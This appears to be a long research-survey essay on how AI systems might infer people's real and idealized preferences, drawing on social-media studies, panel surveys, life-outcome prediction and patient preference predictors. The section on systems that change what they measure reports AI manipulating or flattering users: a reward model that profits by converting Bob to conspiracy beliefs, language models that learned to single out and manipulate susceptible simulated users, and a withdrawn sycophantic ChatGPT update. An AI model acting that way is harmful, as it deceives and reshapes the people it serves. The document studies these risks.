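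Idealized preferences would need a different kind of test. Researchers would have to build the simulation from what a person said before learning or deliberating, have it predict what the person would think afterward, and compare its prediction with what the person actually thought. They would also have to check whether the simulation did better than assuming that the person's first answer would stay the same.

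## What behavior on online platforms shows about what people value

Park and colleagues' interviews did not help predict how people would share money. Past choices might be a better guide, because people can act on tastes and habits they cannot describe. A woman who says she has no particular taste in music may play slow piano pieces every night, and a music service can recommend more of them without her having to describe the preference. Her listening record captures some of her tacit knowledge about what she likes.

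### What likes and clicks can predict

In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used the Facebook pages that more than 58,000 volunteers had liked to predict facts about them. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. Some useful clues had no obvious connection to what they predicted. For example, liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence.

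In 2015, Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared a similar model with people who knew the participants. The model's personality estimates correlated at 0.56 with participants' own questionnaire scores, compared with 0.49 for the people who knew them. The model needed about ten likes to do better than a colleague and about 300 to do better than a spouse. These figures measure agreement with what people said about themselves, so they do not show that likes reveal anything people didn't report. The model also predicted a few things, including substance use, more accurately than the questionnaire scores did. This is better evidence that likes reveal something unreported, though it does not show whether people who use drugs are glad that they do.

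In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tried to predict what people would like to want. They showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. People reacted to each post by indicating whether they would read the article now or save it for later, then rated how much they actually wanted to read it and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers trained a model to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from people's reactions to the other 42. They then used the model to recommend articles to 6,488 new people, who gave only their reactions.

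The two predictions pointed to different articles for 2,504 of these people. Of those who were recommended the article they were predicted to actually want, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% of those who were recommended the article they were predicted to ideally want. Everyone then read the recommended article. People enjoyed the "actual" articles more, but rated the "ideal" ones higher for making them better off (3.91 versus 3.20 on a seven-point scale). They would also have paid about a fifth more for the service that recommended the "ideal" articles.

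Behavior can therefore help predict people's ideals as well as their next click. But the model could connect the two only because the first group had stated their ideals. Saving an article for later is also more deliberate than most behavior that platforms record. The stated ideals were quick ratings, and they may partly reflect what people think they ought to say, as when the "ideal" model favored personal finance tips over a paternity scandal.

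### When engagement and endorsement differ

Most social media platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. Here, people endorse a post if they say they want to see posts like it. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how far engagement and endorsement differ on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had selected for each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all these tweets in random order.

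The researchers reported differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary. Compared with the recent tweets, the selected ones expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility toward the other political side (0.24 SD). They also left readers feeling worse about that side (−0.17 SD). Users wanted to see the selected political tweets less than the recent ones (−0.18 SD), although Twitter had found in its own experiments that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

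Across all tweets, however, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection (0.06 SD). Engagement was therefore somewhat useful as a guide to what they endorsed, but it was a bad guide for political tweets. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets in a row is different from scrolling past them.

Milli and colleagues also selected the ten tweets each user had rated highest. These tweets were less angry and less partisan, mostly because the selection left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the user's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. People's considered judgment might be fairer than their ratings, so a feed that follows those ratings could still be far from their idealized preferences.

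Ratings of single posts also miss some of what people want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that its young adult participants cared about the balance of perspectives across a whole feed. Someone can want variety without especially wanting any one post, so no single click would show that preference.

Some kinds of behavior are closer to people's stated values than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American X users about 19 values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the posts expressed the values in the user's order of priority, and −1 would mean the reverse order. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts that users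 had chosen to follow, but −0.15 for the values that the algorithm tended to promote from among those posts.

Users' likes and reposts fitted their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Their replies showed almost no correlation with their values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X had once weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that people argued with posts they disliked and the algorithm then showed them more. They have not tested this directly, and their engagement data came from only 149 people. However, 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that angry replies had this effect. Bier said X had since started to favor replies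 to friends and that this had greatly reduced the problem.

An angry reply can be good evidence of what someone values. A man who argues against a post mocking disabled people shows that he cares how others treat them. Interpreting his reply as a request for more such posts is a mistake.

### Why a longer session can be worth less

Even a platform that cared only about its users' welfare could misread their behavior. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more chips, or may hope that someone takes the bowl away.

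In their model, a user has a thoughtful side and an impulsive side. After each post, the thoughtful side still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, the user leaves unless the latest post triggers the impulse to see another, which happens with probability *p*. A post is worth *v* to the thoughtful side while it wants more and nothing afterward, and the time that each post takes up is worth *W*. On average, for a user who visits at all:

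- session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1, *q* is 0.8 and *p* is 0. The user sees five posts and gains 5. If the platform makes its posts harder to stop watching, so that *p* rises to 0.8, the user sees nine posts but gains only 1, because the last four waste time. If it instead makes posts that stay interesting longer, so that *q* rises to 8/9 while *p* remains 0, the platform records the same nine posts, but the user gains 9.

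If *p* rises above 5/6 in the first case, visits do the user more harm than good and the thoughtful side stops opening the app. A heavy user may then suddenly delete their account. The platform learns from this only after a long period in which its figures kept improving. It could learn sooner by asking people whether they were glad they had stayed.

### Limits people set for themselves

Some behavior shows that people want to restrain their other behavior. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that measured their phone use. The researchers let some of them set optional daily time limits that took effect the next day. Of this group, 89% used the limits, and the group's social media use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants would have paid an average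 of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results with an economic model and estimated that people would use social media 31% less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no problems with self-control. These problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. *Digital Addiction* (2022), the original article on the experiment, also reported that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems, so the limits they chose may understate the problems.

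The participants had volunteered through Facebook advertisements, and the researchers guided them in setting limits that matched their stated ideals. Fewer people would probably have used the feature with less guidance. The limits had no statistically clear effect on overall well-being. Still, people who pay to block their own access later give much stronger evidence of a conflict than people who only say they use their phones too much.

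Screen-time data can't show whether the earlier plan or the later scrolling was the mistake, so the 31% figure depends on assuming that the plan is what the person really wants. That is plausible for someone who loses sleep every night, but less so for a man who sets a strict limit in a gloomy mood and is later glad to spend an evening talking with friends online.

### Three explanations of one record

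Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this difficulty is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores how much the person wants each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into choices. Even an observer who knows what the person would choose in every possible situation cannot tell which reward function and planner the person has, because many pairs produce exactly the same choices.

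Suppose Nora makes the three choices in the table. The last three columns show how much she wants each option under three explanations, with the option she chose listed first.

| Nora's choice | Competent agent | Agent that does the opposite | Agent that wants nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 8 p.m., videos instead of a novel | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| At midnight, more videos instead of sleep | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
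| On Sunday, a call to her mother instead of videos | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Three explanations fit the record of Nora's choices perfectly. She could be competent and take the option with the higher number, she could reliably do the opposite of what she wants and take the lower one, or she could want nothing and follow a fixed rule that happens to list these choices. Observing her for longer would not help, because we could extend each column to cover whatever she did next.

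An AI could use any of the three explanations to predict Nora's behavior, but it would treat her very differently depending on which one it acted on. It would line up more videos at midnight under the first, stop her from calling her mother under the second, and have no reason to do anything for her under the third. Most people would choose a fourth explanation, in which Nora enjoys some videos, loves her mother, and stays up too late because she finds it hard to stop watching.

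Preferring the simplest explanation does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a combination of wants and planner. Any combination that fits Nora contains enough information to produce her full list of choices. A few more lines of code turn that list into any of the three explanations in the table, so all three are close to the simplest possible. The fourth is probably longer because it also has to specify when she errs and by how much, though they argue for this without proving it. They do prove that reversing both the wants and the planner in the fourth gives another explanation of almost the same length, in which Nora hates her mother and is bad at avoiding her.

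This obstacle differs from the one Hayek described because the AI already has all the facts about Nora's behavior. It is closer to the problem of inferring someone's purified preferences from two inconsistent prices they give for a mug, but it arises even when a person's choices are consistent.

### Assumptions that break the tie

The AI needs normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. Engineers often assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones and make mistakes at random. This rules out the agent that does the opposite of what it wants and the agent that wants nothing. But if Nora stays up watching videos every night, her mistake is not random, and the assumption wrongly implies that she prefers videos to sleep.

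Designers can have the AI assume that people have a specific bias, such as giving too much weight to the present. The AI can then treat Nora's late nights as an error and infer that she wants to sleep. This assumption comes from psychology, but psychologists identified the bias partly by judging that people who act this way are failing to get what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same kind of judgment when they take the thoughtful side's preferences as the user's real ones.

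Another option is to trust what Nora says, such as when she sets a time limit and says she wants more sleep. The AI must then assume that she is mostly sincere and knows something about herself. This assumption is very safe in ordinary life, but the record cannot prove it. Her words are also behavior, and an agent that always did the opposite of what it wanted might say the opposite too.

Looking inside a person's head might provide evidence that behavior does not. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that his cards are better. If we could see that her decision depended on the odds and not on his confidence, we would know she wanted the money. But this works only if we already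 know which parts of her thinking represent the odds and which represent Bob, so Yudkowsky's brain readout would also need interpretation.

People usually do all this without difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions we did not learn from behavior alone, since the same proof applies to us. They also point out that our judgments of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person depending on how a question is framed. An AI could learn the common assumptions from the large body of writing about people's motives and mistakes. Its designers would still have to decide to trust those judgments, but that one decision would settle many cases like Nora's. It would help least where people disagree about whether someone is making a mistake, as they do about the altruist who reads the novel that turns people into egoists.

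CEV avoids part of the problem. If Fred's idealized preference is what he would say after long reflection, the AI only has to predict that answer, without separating his wants from his errors today. But the designers also make a normative assumption when they choose the conditions for that reflection.

### Systems that change what they measure

Behavior is even harder to interpret if the system recording it has influenced the person. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then treat the resulting purchases as proof that people like the products.

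*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem mathematically. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100 by his original standards. But it also turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores 100 by his new standards. An AI that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each step breaks even after two steps and is ahead after three. If it plans at least three steps ahead, its best strategy by that measure is to convert him.

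Scoring every step by Bob's original standards prevents this. But if Bob is already a believer when the AI first learns his preferences, the AI will keep him a believer and persuade him again if he begins to doubt. Scoring everything by Bob's final standards is worse, because the AI is not penalized for changing them.

Carroll and colleagues classify CEV as an objective that gives one set of preferences a privileged status. They see nothing wrong with this if the designers pick the right set, but they point out that pursuing someone's preferences can destroy those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. His AI assistant encourages him until he becomes one, and he then hates being a poet. His original preferences imply that the assistant should keep pushing him to write. An idealized Derek who knew how it would turn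 out might give up the ambition, or might accept the unhappiness for the sake of the poems.

They also propose a cautious rule that lets the AI act only if every version of the person it could bring about would consider the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. For Bob, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. All eight objectives they compare either allow objectionable influence or risk making the AI useless. The cases and their numbers are invented, so they show what an AI could have an incentive to do, not how often this happens.

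There is some evidence that real platforms change people's preferences. Allcott and colleagues paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use. Use fell by 39% during the three weeks of payments and was still 8% lower six weeks after they ended, so earlier use seems to create some of the later demand. Evidence on political attitudes is mixed. Milli and colleagues cite a large 2023 experiment in which changing how Facebook and Instagram ranked posts had no significant effect on how people felt about the other party. In another 2023 experiment, published by Germain Gauthier and colleagues in 2026, people who switched from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic one moved toward more conservative positions on several issues. They also followed more conservative activists, and kept following them after the algorithm was switched off. The accounts someone follows may therefore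 reflect the algorithm's past influence as well as the person's values.

Chatbots can adapt to a person much more closely than a feed can. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. In April 2025, a milder problem with real users led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot too flattering. The company said it had given users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more influence on training. It also said the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

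In experiments with about 1,600 people, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. Yet they rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. Asking people what they endorse helped correct Twitter's ranking, but here it would have favored the flattering chatbot.

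These experiments were too short to show whether using an assistant that remembers its user for months would change what the person values. The assistant's records could not show this either, because if it predicted Fred's choices better every month, it might be learning his preferences or changing him to match its model of him. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know how Fred would have changed without it. They could give the assistant to some people at random and compare them with the rest, but this would show only its average effect, not its effect on Fred.

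## Long-term studies of how people's values and lives change

Experiments with feeds and chatbots last for weeks or months, so they cannot show how ten years in a new town would affect someone's values. Panel studies come closer because researchers ask the same people the same questions for years. If adults' values rarely change, an AI could predict most of them by assuming they will stay the same, but it would still have to predict the changes that do occur.

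### Lasting changes and passing ones

People often answer the same question differently when asked again, even two weeks later. The new answer may reflect a change of mind, or just a passing mood or a misread question. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) separated lasting changes from passing ones using the General Social Survey, in which groups of American adults answered questions three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014.

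Researchers have compared two models of how people's answers change over time. In the active updating model, people adjust their last answer in response to new experiences, and the change lasts until something else changes their answer. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed tendency, and moods or events shift their answers away from it only temporarily.

Suppose a woman answers no in 2008 and yes in 2010. If she changed her mind, she will probably say yes again in 2012. If she is wavering around a fixed tendency, her 2008 answer is as good a guide as her 2010 answer. For each of 183 questions, Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated how much weight each earlier answer should get:

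predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

α is a constant, and β measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third. A φ of 0.5 means the first two answers are equally informative, as the settled model implies. A φ near 1 means only the more recent answer matters, as the updating model implies.

Most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 questions (about 40%) showed no evidence of lasting change. One question asked whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 switched sides between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had been wavering, about half (129) would have repeated their new answer in the third interview. The actual number was 147. From the difference, Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, or less than 1% of the sample, showed a lasting change.

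That figure is about half what it should be, because it counts people who really changed their minds among those expected to split evenly. If 37 people changed for good and the other 220 wavered, the 37 and half of the 220 would repeat their new answer, for a total of 147. The rate is therefore about 1.6%, and Kiley and Vaisey's estimates for other questions probably need doubling too. This is still low for two years, but if the rate stayed constant and affected people at random, about 15% would make a lasting change within twenty years, and about a third within the fifty years of growing up that Yudkowsky imagined.

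Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger adults. They also appeared on all six questions about gay rights, at a time when political leaders were changing their positions on the issue. Public opinion on legalizing marijuana was changing too, but mostly because younger people were replacing older ones. A society's values can therefore change a lot while few individuals change theirs. An AI that forecast public opinion fifty years from now would partly be predicting the views of people not yet born, which is different from working out what people alive today would come to think.

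In a second analysis of the same surveys, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) found that the settled model fitted better in 71% of cases and the updating model in 16%. They caution that a view settled for four years may still change if circumstances do.

Longer studies find more change, though still not much. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, analyzed 609 questions from seven panels in five countries, some of which ran for decades. They fitted a straight line to each person's answers over time, then calculated how much of the systematic variation in answers came from people changing during the study and how much from lasting differences between people. Change accounted for 9.4% of this variation for the median question and no more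 than 26% for any question. Its share was largest for subjects such as life satisfaction and confidence in particular leaders, and smallest for those such as religious identity and gender roles.

We can learn little from these averages about the few people who change completely. The formation claim concerns *some* preferences, and a handful of religious conversions would barely affect a figure based on thousands of people who kept their faith. Standard questionnaires also miss preferences that depend on a person's own life, such as how much a man who moved for work cares about his particular town.

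### After a child, a move or an illness

Major life events usually had little effect on people's political views in a study of Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, Keskintürk (2024) tested how six events, including marriage, first parenthood and retirement, affected answers to 40 political questions. For each event, he compared changes in the answers of people who experienced it with changes in the answers of similar people who didn't. The median effect was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Starting work had some larger effects, moving views on immigration by 0.08 to 0.10.

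An average change near zero could result from large changes in opposite directions, if parenthood makes some people more conservative and others less so. Individuals changed more than the averages suggest, by a median of 0.14 over the years they took part, although some of this change is random variation in their answers.

The study also covers only politics. Parenthood is a standard example of a transformative experience, but none of the 40 questions asked parents how much they cared about their child. A woman cannot love a particular child who does not yet exist, but her friends can predict with some confidence that she will love her child once it is born. So the formation claim is true of her love, even though her love is predictable. They would find it much harder to predict whether she will give up her career for the child.

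Migration has changed broader values, at least for a time. The psychologist Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and his colleagues followed Ingrian Finns who moved from Russia to Finland. After the move, the migrants valued security and the welfare of all people more, and power and achievement less. A later follow-up found that some of these changes had partly reversed. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* cites studies that found changes in values after serious illness, war and terrorist attacks.

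Studies that measure values only once before an event and once after it warrant caution. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* describes an Australian study in which the importance people gave to power correlated at only 0.26 with the importance they had given it two years earlier. The correlation for self-direction was 0.58. These low figures could mean that many people changed, or that the questionnaire measured their values poorly. To tell the difference, researchers would need a third measurement, which Kiley and Vaisey had.

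Even if researchers knew exactly how cancer changes people's priorities, they couldn't predict a particular man's future values without knowing whether he would get cancer.

### How much people expect to change

People may also misjudge how much they will change. For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger predicted. In another part of the research, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favorite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favorite band from ten years ago perform now.

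In *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, written for the British Psychological Society, Jarrett (2013) objected that Quoidbach and colleagues relied on people's memories of their former selves instead of following them over time. This is a serious problem for the findings about values, because panel studies find little lasting change in most attitudes. People may be exaggerating how much they used to differ, and their predictions of modest future change may be about right. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues also had data from a separate study that tested the same people about ten years apart. The measured change was close to what people remembered and larger than what they predicted.

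Asking people to answer as their future selves can also hide changes they expect. Suppose a man rates the importance of tradition as 4 and thinks that in ten years he is equally likely to rate it 3 or 5. His best guess is 4, so the researchers would record that he predicted no change, although he is certain he will change. This problem does not explain the concert prices, because people who are unsure of their future taste should pay less for the later concert. People probably do underestimate how much their tastes will change, but the evidence is weaker for their values. An AI should not put much trust in Fred's assurance that he will always feel as he does now.

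### Predicting how lives turn out

A person's later values partly depend on what happens to them, so an AI that forecast those values would often have to forecast events too. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) tested how well researchers could make such forecasts. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams received data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship and eviction, and a caregiver's job loss and participation in job training.

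The teams' predictions were scored with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well.

To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023). They divided prediction error into learning error, which arises because a model has not learned everything it could from the data, and irreducible error, which would remain even if it had. Nautilus' *The Unpredictability of Life* (2024) reports Lundberg's example of a parent who dies after the data end. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects that some error called irreducible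 could be reduced with better data. For example, a father's medical records might show signs that he will die even if a survey of his nine-year-old's family does not.

Most outcomes in the survey were hard to predict, not just those six. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions of 484 outcomes from the same survey, with up to 15,160 models trained for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. The models did much better on the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Outcomes about parents were easier to predict (a median of 0.11) than outcomes about the teenagers (0.02). The study used standard methods, not newer ones built on language models.

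*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) introduced life2vec, a model that treats a person's records of jobs, income, moves and diagnoses as a sequence, much as a language model treats words. It used data from more than six million Danish residents. In a test group in which half the people died within four years, life2vec correctly predicted whether a person would die 78% of the time. It also predicted some answers to personality questions. But death is closely tied to age and illness, which the records cover well, and people who will die are harder to pick out in most real groups, where deaths are far less common.

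A Dutch competition compared this kind of model with simpler ones at predicting births, which depend more on what people want. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which adults aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some models were trained on a survey, with known outcomes for 987 people, and others on government records on about four million people. The F1 score in the table is high only if a model finds most of the people who have a child and raises few false alarms.

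| Method | Survey | Government records |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts such as age and partnership | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Stated intention to have a child | 0.64 | not recorded |
| Language model or life2vec-type model | not tried | 0.57 |
| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes high scores easier to get. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the best survey model still did at least as well as the best model that used government records. Its main advantage was that its data included what people said they intended. This is good evidence for Hayek's view that individuals know things about their plans that official records miss, but it also shows that they can pass on some of this knowledge by answering one question.

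The researchers entered their models in 2024, and newer ones may do better. In *LifeSentence* (2026), a language model trained on panel data from about 65,000 people outperformed traditional models across 18 tasks. This suggests that older methods missed some patterns in the data. But the new model could still be wrong about many people, so the result doesn't show that life events have become highly predictable.

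### Missing data, chance and values not yet formed

Missing data probably explain a large part of the failures. In the Dutch competition, very different methods reached similar scores, and the five best models that used government records all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. Training on more than about 100,000 people hardly improved the predictions. Better modeling can extract more from the recorded data, but it cannot recover an intention that nobody asked about. An AI with years of a person's messages would have much of this missing information.

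Chance sets a limit that better modeling cannot remove. Sivak and colleagues estimated the ceilings in the table by simulating a population in which the model had everyone's age, partnership and intentions, and everyone acted on their intentions. The model still made mistakes because luck affects how soon couples who are trying for a child conceive, and some pregnancies and some contraception fail. Better biological data might make a little of this chance predictable, but otherwise a better model could only give more accurate odds.

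Values that people have not yet formed are a different kind of obstacle, because nobody can measure them by asking. A better model could still predict some of them, such as a new mother's love for her child, from people who have been through the same experience, but it could not predict values that depend on accidents or on ideas nobody has had yet.

Such a model would also need many examples of people whose values had changed, and lasting changes are rare. On the abortion question, only about 37 people in a sample of 2,259 showed a lasting change. None of these studies tried to predict which people would change their values. Kiley and Vaisey measured how often people changed, while the prediction competitions dealt with grades, evictions and births.

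When an AI extrapolates idealized preferences, no real future will determine which chance events happen. Someone has to decide whether Fred's imagined fifty years include a serious illness, a move abroad or a chance friendship. If these would leave him with different values, even a perfect model of their effects would not determine which of them the designers should include.

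## Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak

Doctors already have to ask what patients would want if they could decide for themselves, because many are unconscious or too confused to do so. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months later she was in a vegetative state and depended on tube feeding. She had not written an advance directive (written instructions for future treatment), and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about what she would have wanted.

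In many countries, whoever decides for S must use substituted judgment, which means choosing as she would if she could. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. The factual question requires a modest extrapolation, to an S who understands her condition and can decide, but who has not had fifty years of growing up. If nobody can predict what she would want, CEV's longer extrapolations look much less promising, though success with S would not show that they are feasible.

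According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020), at least 70% of deaths in US intensive care units follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves.

### How often relatives are right

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarize their 2006 review of 16 studies. The studies covered 2,595 patients, each paired with the surrogate, usually a relative, who would decide for them. The patients said which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, and the surrogates separately predicted their answers. For example, patients said whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped when they had been in a coma for months after a stroke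 and were unlikely to wake. Across 151 situations, surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time.

Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than those assigned by law, and several studies found that doctors were even less accurate. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy, though this is the least secure of these findings. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), a review that found a median accuracy of 71%, includes one study in which prior discussion was associated with much higher accuracy. In another, surrogates did better after hearing the patient talk about their values with a member of the research team.

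Raw accuracy can make surrogates look better informed than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013), 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment after a stroke, and each patient's surrogate predicted the answer. Surrogates were right 96% of the time, but 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so always predicting yes would have been slightly more accurate. Surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused the drug.

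Surrogates may go wrong partly because they expect others to share their preferences. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in relationships about end-of-life decisions. Participants predicted that their partners would choose much as they would. People also overestimate how well they know their partners' wishes. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) compared what 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over believed about their partners' wishes with what the partners said. More than 80% thought they knew these wishes rather well or very well. Yet 27% were wrong about whether their partner would want resuscitation, and others didn't know. 42% were wrong about how much it mattered to their partner to choose where to die.

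### Predicting from similar people

Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a rule that uses no information about the individual except the prognosis. Surveys suggested that most Americans want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise refuse it, so the rule predicts this for every patient. In the situations where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates, who knew the patients personally, were right 78.4% of the time. These situations were probably easier than the ones left out, and Shalowitz and colleagues had to decide whether vague prognoses counted as good or bad.

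However, the rule and the relatives may be wrong about different people. In one US survey, 75% of adults said they would not want to stay alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule will be wrong about everyone else, including people who want treatment because of their religion, which a relative would at least know about.

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) explains that researchers would survey many people about their background, health, values and experiences, and about what they would want in various medical situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of people similar to the patient to estimate how likely the patient is to want a treatment.

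### A test with Swiss survey data

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first such predictor to use machine learning. They used data from 1,811 people in the same Swiss survey that Meier and colleagues used. The survey asked people to imagine that their heart or breathing had stopped and say whether they would want doctors to resuscitate them (Vilpert, Meier and colleagues, 2023, *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life*). Starke and colleagues trained one model on demographics, another on information that medical records are likely to contain, and a third on richer data about people's preferences. The highest accuracy was 70.6%. All three models did better than the participants' partners, who were right about 58% of the time according to a podcast episode on the research, Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know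 Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*.

In Vilpert and colleagues' sample, 58.6% of people wanted resuscitation, so always predicting yes would have been right about 59% of the time. The best model was about 12 percentage points more accurate.

The models' advantage over partners is probably smaller than it looks, because many partners answered that they did not know. In Meier and colleagues' sample, 27% gave a wrong answer. If the share was similar here, and "don't know" counted as a failure, then of every 100 partners, about 58 were right, 27 were wrong and 15 said they did not know. Those who made a prediction would have been right about 68% of the time, close to the best model's accuracy. Most of that model's advantage would then come from always giving an answer. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to admit to not knowing, as some partners did, when spread is high.

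All the participants could still speak for themselves and were answering a question about an imaginary emergency. Some also seem to have misjudged what they were choosing. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, found that older Swiss adults who overestimated people's chances of surviving resuscitation were more likely to want it. A model that correctly predicts such a wish is like one that predicts that Fred will ask for box A.

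### Training a model on one patient's records

Predictions based on group statistics are wrong for patients whose wishes differ from those of similar people. To address this, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized predictor in 2024, a language model further trained on the patient's emails, social media posts, medical records and earlier treatment decisions. People could also fill in questionnaires in advance or make a series of choices designed to show which trade-offs they would accept. The model would estimate which treatment the patient would want, how certain the patient would be, and how much they would want their family involved. It might predict that S would want tube feeding to continue even if most women her age would not.

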